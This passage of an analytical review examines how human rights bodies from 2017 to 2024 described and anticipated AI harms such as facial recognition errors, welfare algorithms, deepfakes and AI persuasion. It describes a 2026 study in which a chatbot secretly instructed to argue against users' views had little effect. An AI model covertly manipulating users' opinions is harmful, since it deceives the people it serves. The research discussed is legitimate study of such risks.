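Andersen looked furthest ahead, describing possible future harms to most of the rights in the survey. She warned that facial recognition would lead police to arrest the wrong people, and that this would happen more often to people who are not white. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter on a security video.

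Andersen also warned about deepfakes, which are realistic but false recordings of real people. In 2018 nobody appeared to have used one in a real propaganda campaign, but Andersen thought governments might soon use them to show world leaders declaring war or provoking conflict. A fake video close to what Andersen had described appeared in March 2022, during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms, but it was crude and few people seem to have believed it.

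ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International expected AI to make it easier to identify protesters. In 2023, in *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a man's rights to privacy and free expression. The authorities had used facial recognition to find and arrest him after he demonstrated alone on the Moscow metro.

These cases confirm that the kinds of harm the authors described did occur, but they do not show how common each became. Measuring that would require counts of arrests, fake videos and identified protesters.

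Warnings based on what AI could not do have held up less well. Kaye wrote that algorithms were "today not capable" of judging cultural context or detecting irony, and that automated moderation would therefore remove too much. Language models now do both far better than the filters of 2018 did, but Kaye was not wrong, because he limited his claim to "today". Andersen predicted that AI's inability to deal with nuance would probably cause more problems in future, which treated a weakness of the time as a lasting one. Kaye also attributed excessive removal to the fact that companies lose little by wrongly deleting a post, which better software does not change.

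Although the survey defined the AI of its day as single-task, Andersen warned about deepfakes and persuasive chatbots, which people now call generative AI. But each warning concerned a separate tool with its own purpose. A single model that can write propaganda, translate it and produce the code to distribute it poses a different regulatory problem, because its developer cannot list its uses in advance.

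### AGI and the end of narrow AI

The 2018 texts contain the ideas that AGI was decades away and that, until then, AI would consist of systems built for one task or domain. The first idea does not imply the second, because AI could become steadily more general even if AGI were fifty years off.

It is too early to judge the estimate that AGI was "decades" away. Decades means at least twenty years, so the estimate would be wrong only if AGI arrived before 2038. Bengio and colleagues still called AGI hypothetical in February 2026. The suggestion that it might be "entirely implausible" is much harder to defend given what agents could do by the end of 2026.

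The expectation that AI would stay narrow proved wrong within about two years, when GPT-3 arrived in 2020. ChatGPT made this obvious to the public in 2022. Kaye and the two campaigning organisations had used chatbots as an example of narrow AI.

Some of these writers were more responsible for this mistake than others. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International limited their paper to narrow AI, which was a choice of subject, not a prediction. Andersen described the systems then in use. Kaye came closest to a forecast when he wrote of continued advances in narrow AI "for the foreseeable future". He predicted only that narrow AI would improve, and it did. But the only other kind of AI he mentioned was a distant AGI, so a reader would reasonably have concluded that nothing else was coming soon. Floridi made the same point more openly with his image of the tree and the Moon, which implied that work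 on narrow systems would not lead to general ones.

The mistake was easy to make because there were only two categories, narrow AI and AGI, so any system that fell short of AGI had to count as narrow. In March 2020, months before GPT-3 appeared, Amnesty International USA's *Comment on Proposed Artificial Intelligence Regulations* still treated the US government's planned rules as applying to "narrow" AI.

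Floridi did not change his mind after GPT-3. In 2022 he wrote that current and foreseeable technologies had "the intelligence of an abacus, i.e., zero", and that machines were becoming able to act successfully without any intelligence. If intelligence requires a kind of understanding that performance cannot demonstrate, no new model could prove him wrong. But people whose benefit claims or job applications depend on such a machine are affected by what it can do and who put it in charge of the decision, whether or not it is intelligent.

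## Council of Europe texts on algorithms, 2017 to 2020

The Council of Europe wrote more about who puts machines in charge of decisions than about whether machines are intelligent. Its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, began in April 2017 with Recommendation 2102, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*. In March 2018, a committee of 13 academics, lawyers and officials published the study *Algorithms and Human Rights*. The Committee of Ministers adopted the *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* in February 2019.

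In 2019 Dunja Mijatović, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, published *Unboxing Artificial Intelligence*, which recommended ten steps to governments. *Responsibility and AI*, a study by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, appeared the same year. In April 2020 the Committee of Ministers adopted Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 on algorithmic systems. That December a committee of government representatives completed a feasibility study for a treaty.

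| Text | Range of tasks | Independence | Expected change | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation 2102 | Profiling, coaching, care and court work | Machines may decide independently, but people answer for them | Too fast for lawmakers, with no dates | Human control and power that people can withdraw |
| *Algorithms and Human Rights* | Preparing or taking decisions that affect the public | Often high, because officials approve results without real review | More complex systems that people understand less | Impact assessments, audits and remedies |
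| 2019 declaration | Predicting and influencing choices | A tool of the company or government that uses it | Growing power to influence people | A line between persuasion and manipulation |
| *Unboxing Artificial Intelligence* | Recommendations, predictions and decisions | Can decide without specific human intervention | No dates | Human control and independent oversight |
| *Responsibility and AI* | Many tasks that people used to do | Can act in ways its developers did not foresee | Growing power, with no dates | Liability that need not depend on fault |
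| CM/Rec(2020)1 | One or more tasks, from sorting data to making decisions | Varies with the system | Rapid development on a large scale | Precaution and repeated impact assessments |
| Feasibility study | Applications with abilities that people associate with human intelligence | Varies with the system | Continuing, with no dates | A binding treaty with non-binding rules beside it |

None of these safeguards depends on a forecast of AGI. The Assembly in 2017 and the ministers in 2019 did not mention AGI, so they did not have to classify every system as either narrow AI or AGI the way the human rights reports of 2018 did.

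### The parliamentarians' robots

Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a French member of parliament, wrote the report behind Recommendation 2102 (Le Déaut, 2017), and Boriss Cilevičs of Latvia wrote a legal opinion on it (Cilevičs, 2017). Both texts have the same title as the recommendation. The Rathenau Institute, a Dutch organisation that studies the social effects of technology, helped Le Déaut. His six examples were self-driving cars, care robots, electronic coaches, software that sorts people into groups, AI in courts, and augmented reality.

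Le Déaut overstated how independent machines were, writing that some robots were "becoming autonomous" and had "a certain type of artificial consciousness". Nothing in the technology of 2017 supported the claim about consciousness. Cilevičs was more careful, admitting that lawyers lacked the expertise to judge a report that "may sound like science fiction". He thought real AI differed from ordinary software because it could learn from new data and produce results that its programmer had not directly envisaged, which is still a fair description of a language model.

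Two months earlier the European Parliament, a body of the European Union, had asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, to make clear who was liable for damage they caused. Cilevičs replied that people are accountable "no matter the circumstances". The Assembly adopted his clause, under which "independent decision making" by AI cannot exempt its "creators, owners and managers" from accountability. This rule works however independent machines become, but it does not divide liability among the three groups, so a victim would still have to find out whom to sue.

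The Assembly also wanted every intelligent machine to stay under human control, and added that "any power it is given must be able to be withdrawn from it". Le Déaut's report includes a more modest version from a European research project, which says the user of a care robot must be able to cancel what it is about to do or switch it off. The Assembly's wording also applies to an agent that writes and runs software, but it doesn't cover actions that nobody can reverse, such as a payment the agent has already sent.

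Recommendation 2102 connected the debates on weapons and on civilian AI, which were usually separate. Le Déaut excluded military robots from his report, but he borrowed the idea of "meaningful human control" from the campaign against autonomous weapons and thought it relevant wherever AI might take critical decisions, including in courts. Cilevičs's committee then proposed a paragraph against the automated selection of people for targeted killing, and the Assembly accepted it.

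The Assembly wrote that it was "increasingly difficult for lawmakers to adapt" to the pace of change in science and technology. As remedies, Le Déaut had suggested "biodegradable rules", meaning laws that parliaments would review regularly, and that national parliaments set up their own offices for assessing new technology. The final recommendation contains neither, only a general call for "new legislative mechanisms".

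### The experts and the operators of algorithms

*Algorithms and Human Rights* covers algorithms rather than robots, and only digital algorithms that affect the public at large. It defines an algorithm as a series of steps for solving a problem. It does not aim to predict all the properties algorithms might have in future, on the grounds that there was "far too little information available" for well-founded decisions.

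The experts judged independence by what people actually do. An official who formally makes a decision may only "rubber stamp" what the software has prepared, for lack of the time, context or skills to decide properly. The experts therefore saw little practical difference between fully and partly automated decisions. They wanted to scrutinise the decision-making around an algorithm more than the algorithm itself, and to hold public bodies responsible for decisions based on it.

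The experts wrote that important elements of decision-making, such as discretion, "cannot be automated". Unlike Kaye, they set no time limit on this claim, and it is now outdated. A language model can weigh the unusual features of a case and explain why a rule should not apply to it. Whether an official should let it do so is a separate question. The experts also argued that a person is entitled to a reasoned and individual decision, and that argument does not depend on what software can do.

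The experts saw more clearly that software built for one purpose might be used for others. Developers of algorithmic tools, they wrote, "may not know their precise future use", while the people who apply the tools may not fully understand how they work. This describes the problem with foundation models, a term researchers introduced three years later. The experts raised it as a difficulty in deciding who should be accountable and left the question open.

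The experts gave the example of Australia and New Zealand, where developers must submit slot machine software to regulators before anyone can play the machines. The standard is precise enough to cap a game's "nominal standard deviation", a measure of how widely its results vary, at 15. Regulators can write such a rule because a slot machine does one thing. The experts doubted that the method would work in the many changing areas of life where people use algorithms. Regulators also lacked expertise, so the experts advised "regulatory restraint" for the time being, with more transparency as a first step. But they wanted public authorities to assess the effects on human rights before using algorithms in any area of administration.

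### Did the ministers foresee persuasive chatbots?

Of these texts, the 2019 declaration covers persuasion, a capability researchers have since measured, in the most detail. The ministers wrote that machine-learning tools had a growing capacity to "influence emotions and thoughts", sometimes subliminally. They warned that "fine grained, sub-conscious and personalised levels of algorithmic persuasion" might affect people's ability to form their own opinions. They expected these tools to work by collecting data about people, sorting them into groups, finding their weaknesses and targeting them. They did not mention chatbots or any other software that tries to persuade users through conversation.

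This was a reasonable account of the evidence at the time. In an experiment published in 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University tried to change the emotions of almost 700,000 users by altering their news feeds without telling them. *Algorithms and Human Rights* described another experiment on Facebook, in which a message showing users which of their friends had voted made them 0.39 per cent more likely to vote. The researchers estimated that it brought out 60,000 extra voters directly and 340,000 more through their friends. Both experiments worked by changing what people saw on a page, without presenting them with an argument.

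Two studies from 2026 tested AI that argues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something neutral, they moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. In the last experiment, AI was over three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children.

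AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that AI persuades by supplying large amounts of information quickly. The test limited length and speed together, so it cannot show which matters more, but either explanation is very different from subliminal influence.

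Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to testing what the ministers feared. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each participant's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but to raise the subject only where this seemed natural. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

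| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

A shift of 0.034 standard deviations is very small, and the estimate of 1 percentage point is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One reason for the weak effect is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income, and the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to encourage such conversations. Even then, 40 per cent never saw a mention. Lack of exposure does not fully explain the weak effect, because even if the whole effect fell on the 60 per cent who did see a mention, it would be about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

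The evidence also gives little support to the ministers' emphasis on personalised messages. Argyle (2025) found that AI messages changed attitudes, but that tailoring them to the individual made them little more persuasive than a single generic message.

The declaration thus anticipated that AI would be able to change political opinions, but not how. The ministers asked states to debate where to draw the line between "permissible persuasion and unacceptable manipulation", and suggested that influence might be unacceptable if it was subliminal, exploited people's weaknesses or biases, or undermined their independence. A chatbot that openly offers twenty accurate facts in favour of one policy does not obviously do any of these things, so the ministers' criteria are least likely to catch the kind of AI persuasion that works best in experiments.

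Velez and colleagues think the danger to democracy is smaller than survey experiments suggest, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument. Their evidence covers one subject and a chatbot instructed to be discreet, and it applies best to a company trying to influence users of its own assistant. A political campaign can start the conversation itself, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange messages with voters. The 2018 experts came closer to this than the ministers did by discussing social bots, which are automated accounts that pose as people but make their arguments openly when they post and reply.

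In 2017, Le Déaut listed chatbots among the machines taking on human features, and he expected people to develop strong feelings for social robots. He asked how to prevent companies from abusing the trust that such machines create. He also warned that the developer of an electronic coach, such as a wristband that advises its wearer on sleep and exercise, might have different interests from the user. The Assembly responded by proposing a right to refuse to be "manipulated or influenced by a 'coach'". This right would cover a chatbot whatever its method of persuasion, but a user would have to know about the influence to refuse it.

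### Responsibility without foresight

Mijatović (2019) warned in February of that year, in *Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights calls for human rights*, that "unfettered technological development may uproot the human rights protection system". She had studied robots in social care and heard from campaigners about automated decisions on benefits. In May she followed with *Unboxing Artificial Intelligence*, which defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes recommendations, predictions or decisions for a given set of objectives.

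This definition covers a system that approves loans or ranks job applicants. It fits generative AI less well, because a poem or a fake photograph is not obviously a recommendation, a prediction or a decision. It also assumes that someone has set the objectives, which is true when an AI agent starts a task but less true of the intermediate goals it chooses along the way. Mijatović's rule on accountability avoids this difficulty. She repeated the substance of Cilevičs's clause and required that a person or organisation always be responsible for a violation, even if nobody directly ordered the act that caused it.

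Yeung examined how the law could put such a rule into practice. She distinguished responsibility for past harm from responsibility for preventing future harm, and compared several legal models. Under negligence, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care, so a court has to ask what the company could have foreseen. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its system causes even if it took care. Yeung argued that those who profit from these systems should also answer for their harmful effects, and that the technology's unpredictability is no excuse.

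The choice between these models determines how much a legal system depends on forecasts of how AI systems will behave. Under negligence, a developer can defend itself by showing that nobody expected a system to behave as it did, and this defence may become more common as systems become more capable. Strict liability removes the defence, but the victim must still prove which system caused the harm. As Yeung also discussed, this is hard when several systems interact.

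### What the term "algorithmic system" does

CM/Rec(2020)1 defines algorithmic systems as applications that perform one or more tasks, such as collecting, sorting and classifying data, making recommendations or taking decisions. The definition refers to the settings in which people use these systems, so it covers a simple scoring formula as well as a neural network, whether or not either is considered intelligent.

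The ministers published the recommendation on 8 April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments were considering digital tracking of their citizens. CPO Magazine's *Council of Europe Drawing the Lines on Algorithmic Decision Making* reported that they asked states to take a "precautionary approach" to developing and using algorithmic systems. Agence Europe's *Committee of Ministers publishes guidelines to prevent human rights violations* linked this approach to the complexity of algorithms and the speed and scale of their development. This was a change from two years earlier, when the experts had advised restraint in regulating the technology.

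The recommendation's main tool is the human rights impact assessment, which public authorities should carry out before they buy a system, during its development and throughout its use. If a city buys software to rank applicants for public housing, for example, an assessor can find out which data the software uses, test whether it puts some groups at a disadvantage, and tell rejected applicants where to complain. The term "algorithmic system" works well here because the operator (the housing department) and the use (ranking applicants) are easy to identify.

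Suppose the same city gives its staff access to a general-purpose language model. One employee uses it to translate letters, another to summarise case files, and a third starts asking it which applicants seem most deserving. The third use creates the same risks as the ranking software, but the city did not buy the model for that purpose, so an assessment at the time of purchase would probably have missed it. Repeated assessments would help only if the city knew how its staff were using the model.

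CM/Rec(2020)1 does not exclude a general model, since its wording allows for "one or more tasks" and it addresses companies that design systems as well as those that use them. The assessment is difficult to carry out, however, because a developer can test a general model for bias or false statements but cannot examine its effect on housing applicants in a city that has not yet bought it. GPT-3 appeared in the same year, so this problem arose almost immediately.

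The December 2020 feasibility study returned to the term "AI" but treated it as a loose label for many techniques. It found that no international treaty dealt specifically with AI and proposed one, which led to the Framework Convention. The study sought a simple definition that did not depend on a particular technology, but still tied it to practices and applications that could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so the problem of software without a fixed use remained.

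### Parliamentarians, experts and ministers

The parliamentarians looked furthest ahead. In 2017 they were already discussing chatbots, emotional attachment to machines and the need to withdraw power from them. It probably helped that an Assembly rapporteur does not speak for a government and so is freer to speculate. That freedom also let Le Déaut write about artificial consciousness. The experts of 2018 made fewer such mistakes because they kept to existing systems and said so.

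The Assembly was also quicker to call for a legally binding instrument. It did so in October 2020, two months before the feasibility study was ready, because companies' voluntary principles were not enough, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly calls for legally binding instrument*.

The ministers, whose words commit governments, usually dealt with risks the organisation was already working on. For example, in *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), their reply to the Assembly's Recommendation 2102 of the same title, they agreed with the Assembly's general direction but referred mostly to a conference on bioethics and the revision of a 1981 treaty on data protection. The data protection committee complained in an appendix that this revision was still unfinished after six years.

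The committee on media had been equally brief that June in the Council of Europe's *CDMSI comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2102 (2017)* (2017). It treated the subject as closely related to the "internet of things" (everyday devices connected to the internet), left data protection to the specialists, and announced the study that became *Algorithms and Human Rights*. Each committee took up the part of the recommendation in its own field, and none was responsible for making sure that people could withdraw power from a machine. The ministers' reply does not mention that safeguard.

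## UN reports on automated decisions, 2019 to 2021

While the Council of Europe drafted general rules for algorithms, two UN special rapporteurs collected cases of how governments and companies were already using them. In *Extreme poverty and human rights*, Alston (2019) described to the General Assembly the "digital welfare state", in which software helps decide who receives support and who loses it. Achiume (2020), the rapporteur on racism, presented *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies* to the Human Rights Council.

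OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021) followed in September 2021. The broadest text of these years is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021.

### Software that sorts, scores and watches people

Alston wrote that welfare authorities use digital technology to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish". None of these verbs refers to creating anything. He found six uses: checking identity, assessing eligibility, calculating and paying benefits, detecting fraud, scoring risk, and communicating with claimants. The communication he described was through online forms and portals, not conversational software.

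Much of this software was simple but had a lot of power. In Australia, jobseekers had to record their activities on a digital dashboard. The system only applied fixed rules, but if jobseekers missed an obligation, it could suspend their payments without any official making a decision. In Ontario, a system built on a standard IBM package made errors in 1,132 cases, involving about 140 million Canadian dollars. Caseworkers there reportedly resorted to subterfuge to get fair results for claimants.

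One of Alston's objections depends on how limited the software was. He criticised "the robotic application of rules", which takes no account of a claimant's reason for missing an appointment, such as caring for a relative. A language model can read the claimant's explanation and allow for it, so this objection is weaker now. His main argument applies whatever the software can do. He held that welfare technologies reflect "political choices made by humans", and that governments often introduced them alongside budget cuts and harsher sanctions. The same is true of his demand that claimants always have a real alternative to the digital system, which would make sense however good the system became.

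Achiume took her description of AI from researchers at the AI Now Institute, who called AI systems "classification technologies that differentiate, rank, and categorize". This fits her examples well, such as an American health-care algorithm that used patients' past costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Because less money had been spent on Black patients' care, the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Its developers had considered it blind to race because race was not one of its inputs. The description fits less well with models that write or translate text, although these can also discriminate, for instance in how they portray people.

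Two of Achiume's examples were closer to later AI. Prometea, a program used in Buenos Aires, suggested rulings in simple disputes, such as those over taxi licences, by comparing the facts with earlier cases. Judges approved 96 per cent of its suggestions. Achiume feared that they trusted the software too much, but the approval rate doesn't show whether they did, because most suggestions in simple cases may have been correct. A better test would be to include some wrong suggestions and see how many the judges rejected.

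She also discussed social media bots, which political campaigns used in 50 of 70 countries surveyed in 2019. Before the 2018 American election, bots made up 28 per cent of the Twitter accounts posting antisemitic messages and produced 43 per cent of those messages. She was concerned about how widely bots spread such messages and did not consider that software might soon write them.

Achiume wrote that more perfect modelling would not "cure" discrimination, because its causes were political, social and economic. She therefore wanted governments to assess the effect on racial equality before adopting any system, to use only systems that outsiders could audit, and to ban some uses until they had reduced the risk enough. The assessment and the ban can apply to any kind of AI, but the audit requirement is harder to meet with a model that has thousands of uses.

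### OHCHR's picture of AI in 2021

OHCHR noted that AI had no generally accepted definition. It used Kaye's definition but left out his description of AI as narrow, so its definition still fits ChatGPT. OHCHR's assumptions about AI appear instead in its examples, which come from four sectors.

| Sector | What the software does | A harm that OHCHR described |
|---|---|---|
| Policing, security, courts and borders | Forecasts crime, recognises faces and guesses emotions | A mistaken forecast or match leads to a search or an arrest |
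| Public services | Helps decide on benefits, looks for fraud and flags families for visits | Poor and minority neighbourhoods come under more suspicion |
| Employment | Selects applicants and monitors staff | A hiring system trained on past choices rejects qualified women |
| Online information | Ranks, recommends and removes posts | A platform suggests a violent person to their victim as a friend |

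In every row, the software judges people or material that people have produced.

OHCHR wrote that such judgements go wrong because the results are probabilistic, the data are often doubtful, and people use inadequate tools. It cited a review of hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its risks, none of which was fit for clinical use. Like Andersen, it warned that small error rates matter at scale. OHCHR concluded that an AI forecast should not by itself give police reasonable suspicion, because it is only a probability. But reasonable suspicion is also a matter of probability, so a very accurate forecast would weaken this argument. Alston argued more convincingly that a prediction drawn from the behaviour of a whole population is a questionable basis for deciding one person's rights.

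This account of error only partly fits a language model. The model's answers are also probabilistic, and it may invent a criminal conviction for a real person. But testers can measure how often a fraud detector is wrong because it answers only one question. Users can ask a language model about anything, and its error rate on one kind of question is a poor guide to its error rate on another.

OHCHR distinguished opacity caused by company and government secrecy from opacity caused by systems that are hard for anyone to explain. It said that machine-learning systems may find patterns that are "difficult or impossible to explain", but that the systems need not be "entirely inscrutable". It asked states to require adequate explanations for every AI-supported decision that could significantly affect human rights.

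OHCHR also wanted organisations to tell people when an AI system would use their personal data. An employer that analyses its staff's emails can do this, but the developer of a model trained on much of the public web would have to notify almost everyone who had ever posted there.

### What the 2021 report left out

OHCHR's 16-page report does not discuss software that writes text, synthetic images, sound or video, or general-purpose models. GPT-3 was more than a year old when the report came out. OpenAI's researchers had published their paper on it on 28 May 2020, the second day of OHCHR's two-day expert seminar for the report.

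The experts at the seminar could hardly have known about it, but OHCHR had almost sixteen months to take it into account. OHCHR submitted the report after the deadline to include the most recent information, and it cited a July 2021 article on the failed COVID-19 tools.

The mandate explains part of the omission. The Human Rights Council had asked about privacy, naming profiling, automated decision-making and machine learning. Few public authorities were using GPT-3 in 2021, so there were few victims to write about. However, OHCHR went well beyond privacy when it discussed how platforms affect people's ability to form opinions, and it should have included software that can produce unlimited text in that discussion.

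OHCHR called its report "a snapshot of the constantly evolving AI landscape". The subjects it listed for further work were health, education, housing, financial services, biometrics, accountability for data, and discrimination. It expected the same kinds of AI to spread into more areas of life, but gave no sign that it expected new kinds.

### The moratorium and the facial recognition example

OHCHR asked states to ban AI applications that cannot operate within human rights law, such as government systems that score citizens' social behaviour. For other high-risk systems, it proposed a moratorium on sale and use until adequate safeguards exist, because assessing and addressing risks takes time. In particular, it said authorities should not use remote biometric recognition (identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) in public spaces, at least until they can show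 that it complies with privacy standards, has no significant accuracy problems and does not discriminate.

Like the Human Rights Committee's condition on autonomous weapons, this puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the technology. The privacy condition matters most in the long run, because better software could meet the condition on accuracy but would also make surveillance more effective. OHCHR warned that recognition systems let authorities track people wherever they go in public.

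Suppose a city adopts this moratorium and its police want to buy a live facial recognition system. The system finds faces in camera footage, turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the sets for photographs on a watch list. If two sets are similar enough, it alerts an officer. Because the product has one purpose, the city can recognise it from the contract and refuse to buy it.

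Suppose the police instead buy a general-purpose model to translate witness statements, summarise files and draft letters. The model also accepts images and can match faces. An officer connects it to a street camera, gives it forty photographs and asks it to report when anyone in them walks past.

The moratorium on use still forbids what the officer is doing. The moratorium on sale doesn't stop the police from buying the model unless the city classes the whole model as high-risk, which would mean giving up the translations as well. OHCHR's test for an outright ban doesn't rule out the model either, since a model that translates statements can plainly operate within human rights law. The police can therefore lawfully own a model with the forbidden capability, and the city will discover the misuse only if it checks what officers ask the model to do. The model's developer might train it to refuse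 such requests, but then people's protection would depend on a company's choice.

The officer could also ask the model to follow a woman with a red rucksack from camera to camera, which would fall outside OHCHR's description of biometric recognition. OHCHR described it as comparing features such as a face, voice or gait with those in a database, and a rucksack is not a bodily feature. The woman would be just as unable to attend a demonstration unobserved as if the model had recognised her face.

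A rule that bans police from identifying or following people in public by any automated means would cover all three cases. The city would also need to keep records of how officers use general-purpose models. The named moratorium would still be worth having, because a dedicated system is probably faster and cheaper for scanning a crowd.

### UNESCO's open definition

UNESCO defined its restriction by purpose, recommending that nobody use AI systems for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", so it applies equally to general-purpose and dedicated models. But "mass surveillance" is vaguer than "remote biometric recognition", and a police force could argue that looking for forty people is not mass surveillance.

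UNESCO declined to give a single definition of AI because such a definition "would need to change over time". It described AI systems as processing information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, usually with some reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control, and as having "varying degrees of autonomy". Planning and autonomy are central to the AI agents of 2026, so this description fits them better than OHCHR's examples do. UNESCO also listed automated journalism among the issues AI raises, a year before ChatGPT was released.

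The UNESCO Recommendation also says that, in the long term, AI could challenge "humans' special sense of experience and agency", with consequences for people's autonomy and dignity. This forecast is weak because it gives no date and does not explain how the change would happen, so almost no event could contradict it. The Recommendation's practical rules are more specific. A human should make the final decision where the effects are irreversible or a life is at stake, people should hand over control only in limited contexts, and AI systems should not have legal personality.

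UNESCO also asked states to build anticipation into their governance of AI and to review laws regularly "in line with the rapid development of new technologies". It did not specify how often, so a government that reviewed its AI law every five years could claim to comply, and the whole text is voluntary. Still, UNESCO planned for its assumptions to go out of date. This was probably easier for UNESCO because its subject was ethics and it had set out to address both "known and unknown impacts", while the rapporteurs started from documented cases.

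### Evidence that the warnings about harm were right

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. At the request of bodies such as municipalities and the tax authority, a minister linked their records on people's work, taxes, property, housing and benefits. The system then produced a "risk report" on anyone who seemed worth investigating. The authorities did not inform these people separately, though people could ask whether they were in the register.

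Alston submitted a brief against SyRI in September 2019. In February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind the system violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes the use of SyRI as "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The ruling removed the law's binding effect. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, the judges accepted that detecting fraud was a "pressing social need" but found no fair balance between that aim and the intrusion.

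The ruling supports Alston's warning about secret risk scores, although it does not show how many people were wrongly accused. OHCHR cited the case nineteen months later and added that SyRI had targeted poor and minority neighbourhoods. The facts set out by The Hague District Court partly support this. Between 2008 and 2014, 22 projects used SyRI or a predecessor, and 19 of the 21 completed projects focused on particular neighbourhoods.

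The Australian "robo-debt" scheme harmed far more people with even simpler software. Alston called it automated data-matching, which is more accurate than Achiume's description of it as machine learning. The software spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned 13,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, the software counted 500 dollars of income in every fortnight, so they appeared to owe money.

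Achiume reported that the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week for six months, and that an investigation estimated that 20 to 40 per cent were wrong. That is 100,000 to 210,000 mistaken letters, whose recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. In July 2023 an Australian royal commission found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

Achiume cited a 2019 review of 189 facial recognition algorithms, many of which were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one. Such an error can lead to a wrongful arrest, as it did for Robert Williams in Detroit. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, however, the software identified the right man, so greater accuracy would not have protected him.

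## Responses to generative AI, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, fourteen months after OHCHR published a report on AI and privacy that did not cover software that generates text. On 18 February 2023, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned that recent advances in AI posed a grave threat to human rights, according to Dawn's *AI poses ‘serious risk’ for human rights, says UN* (2023). On 12 July, Türk asked where the limits of AI should lie in *Artificial intelligence must be based on human rights* (2023). The UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 53/29, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023), two days later.

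In November 2023, the UN B-Tech Project, OHCHR's project on technology companies, released three papers on generative AI, which it announced in *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023). OHCHR presented a "mapping report" on digital technology in July 2024. That September, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

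| Text | Date | Time after ChatGPT | Treatment of generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türk's first warning | February 2023 | 11 weeks | Refers to recent advances in AI |
| Türk's speech on limits | July 2023 | 7 months | Names ChatGPT but takes most examples from older systems |
| Resolution 53/29 | July 2023 | 7 months | Mentions only synthetic images |
| B-Tech papers | November 2023 | 12 months | Main subject |
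| Mapping report | July 2024 | 19 months | Reviews earlier UN work on digital technology |
| *Governing AI for Humanity* | September 2024 | Almost 22 months | Treats it as part of general-purpose AI |

The B-Tech papers appeared three and a half years after GPT-3, which came out 30 months before ChatGPT. ChatGPT is the fairer starting point for measuring the delay of an office that responds to victims, because few people had used a language model before it, but an office that wanted to prepare for the technology could have started when GPT-3 appeared.

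### Two texts from July 2023

The Council adopted Resolution 53/29 when it did more because of its calendar than because of ChatGPT. Global Partners Digital (2023), a digital rights organisation, explains that the resolution renewed one from 2019 that had asked for a study of new technologies. The Council had already renewed the 2019 resolution once, in 2021. If a model had been released just after one of these renewals, the next would have been almost two years away.

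States adopted the resolution without a vote. They listed seven uses of AI that can endanger human rights without safeguards: identification, tracking, profiling, facial recognition, "the generation of synthetic photorealistic images", behavioural prediction and the scoring of individuals. Six of these involve software used to monitor or assess people, like OHCHR's examples in 2021. Image generation, the other use, covers tools such as Midjourney but not text generators such as ChatGPT. The states expected AI to intensify disinformation, which text generators can do, but they never used the term "generative AI".

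Some of their safeguards also suit the older software better. They wanted training data to be accurate, relevant and representative, and auditors to check it for bias. An auditor can do this with ten years of hiring records, but hardly with a large part of the public web. They also asked for adequate explanations of "artificial intelligence-supported decisions". If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, no official or company has made a decision about the patient, so this safeguard doesn't clearly apply. The broader demands for impact assessments, human oversight and effective remedies clearly apply in such a case.

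The states acknowledged that technology might change "at an exponential pace", but none of the resolution's nine numbered paragraphs sets a faster timetable. They gave OHCHR a year to prepare the mapping report and two years for another report on technology companies.

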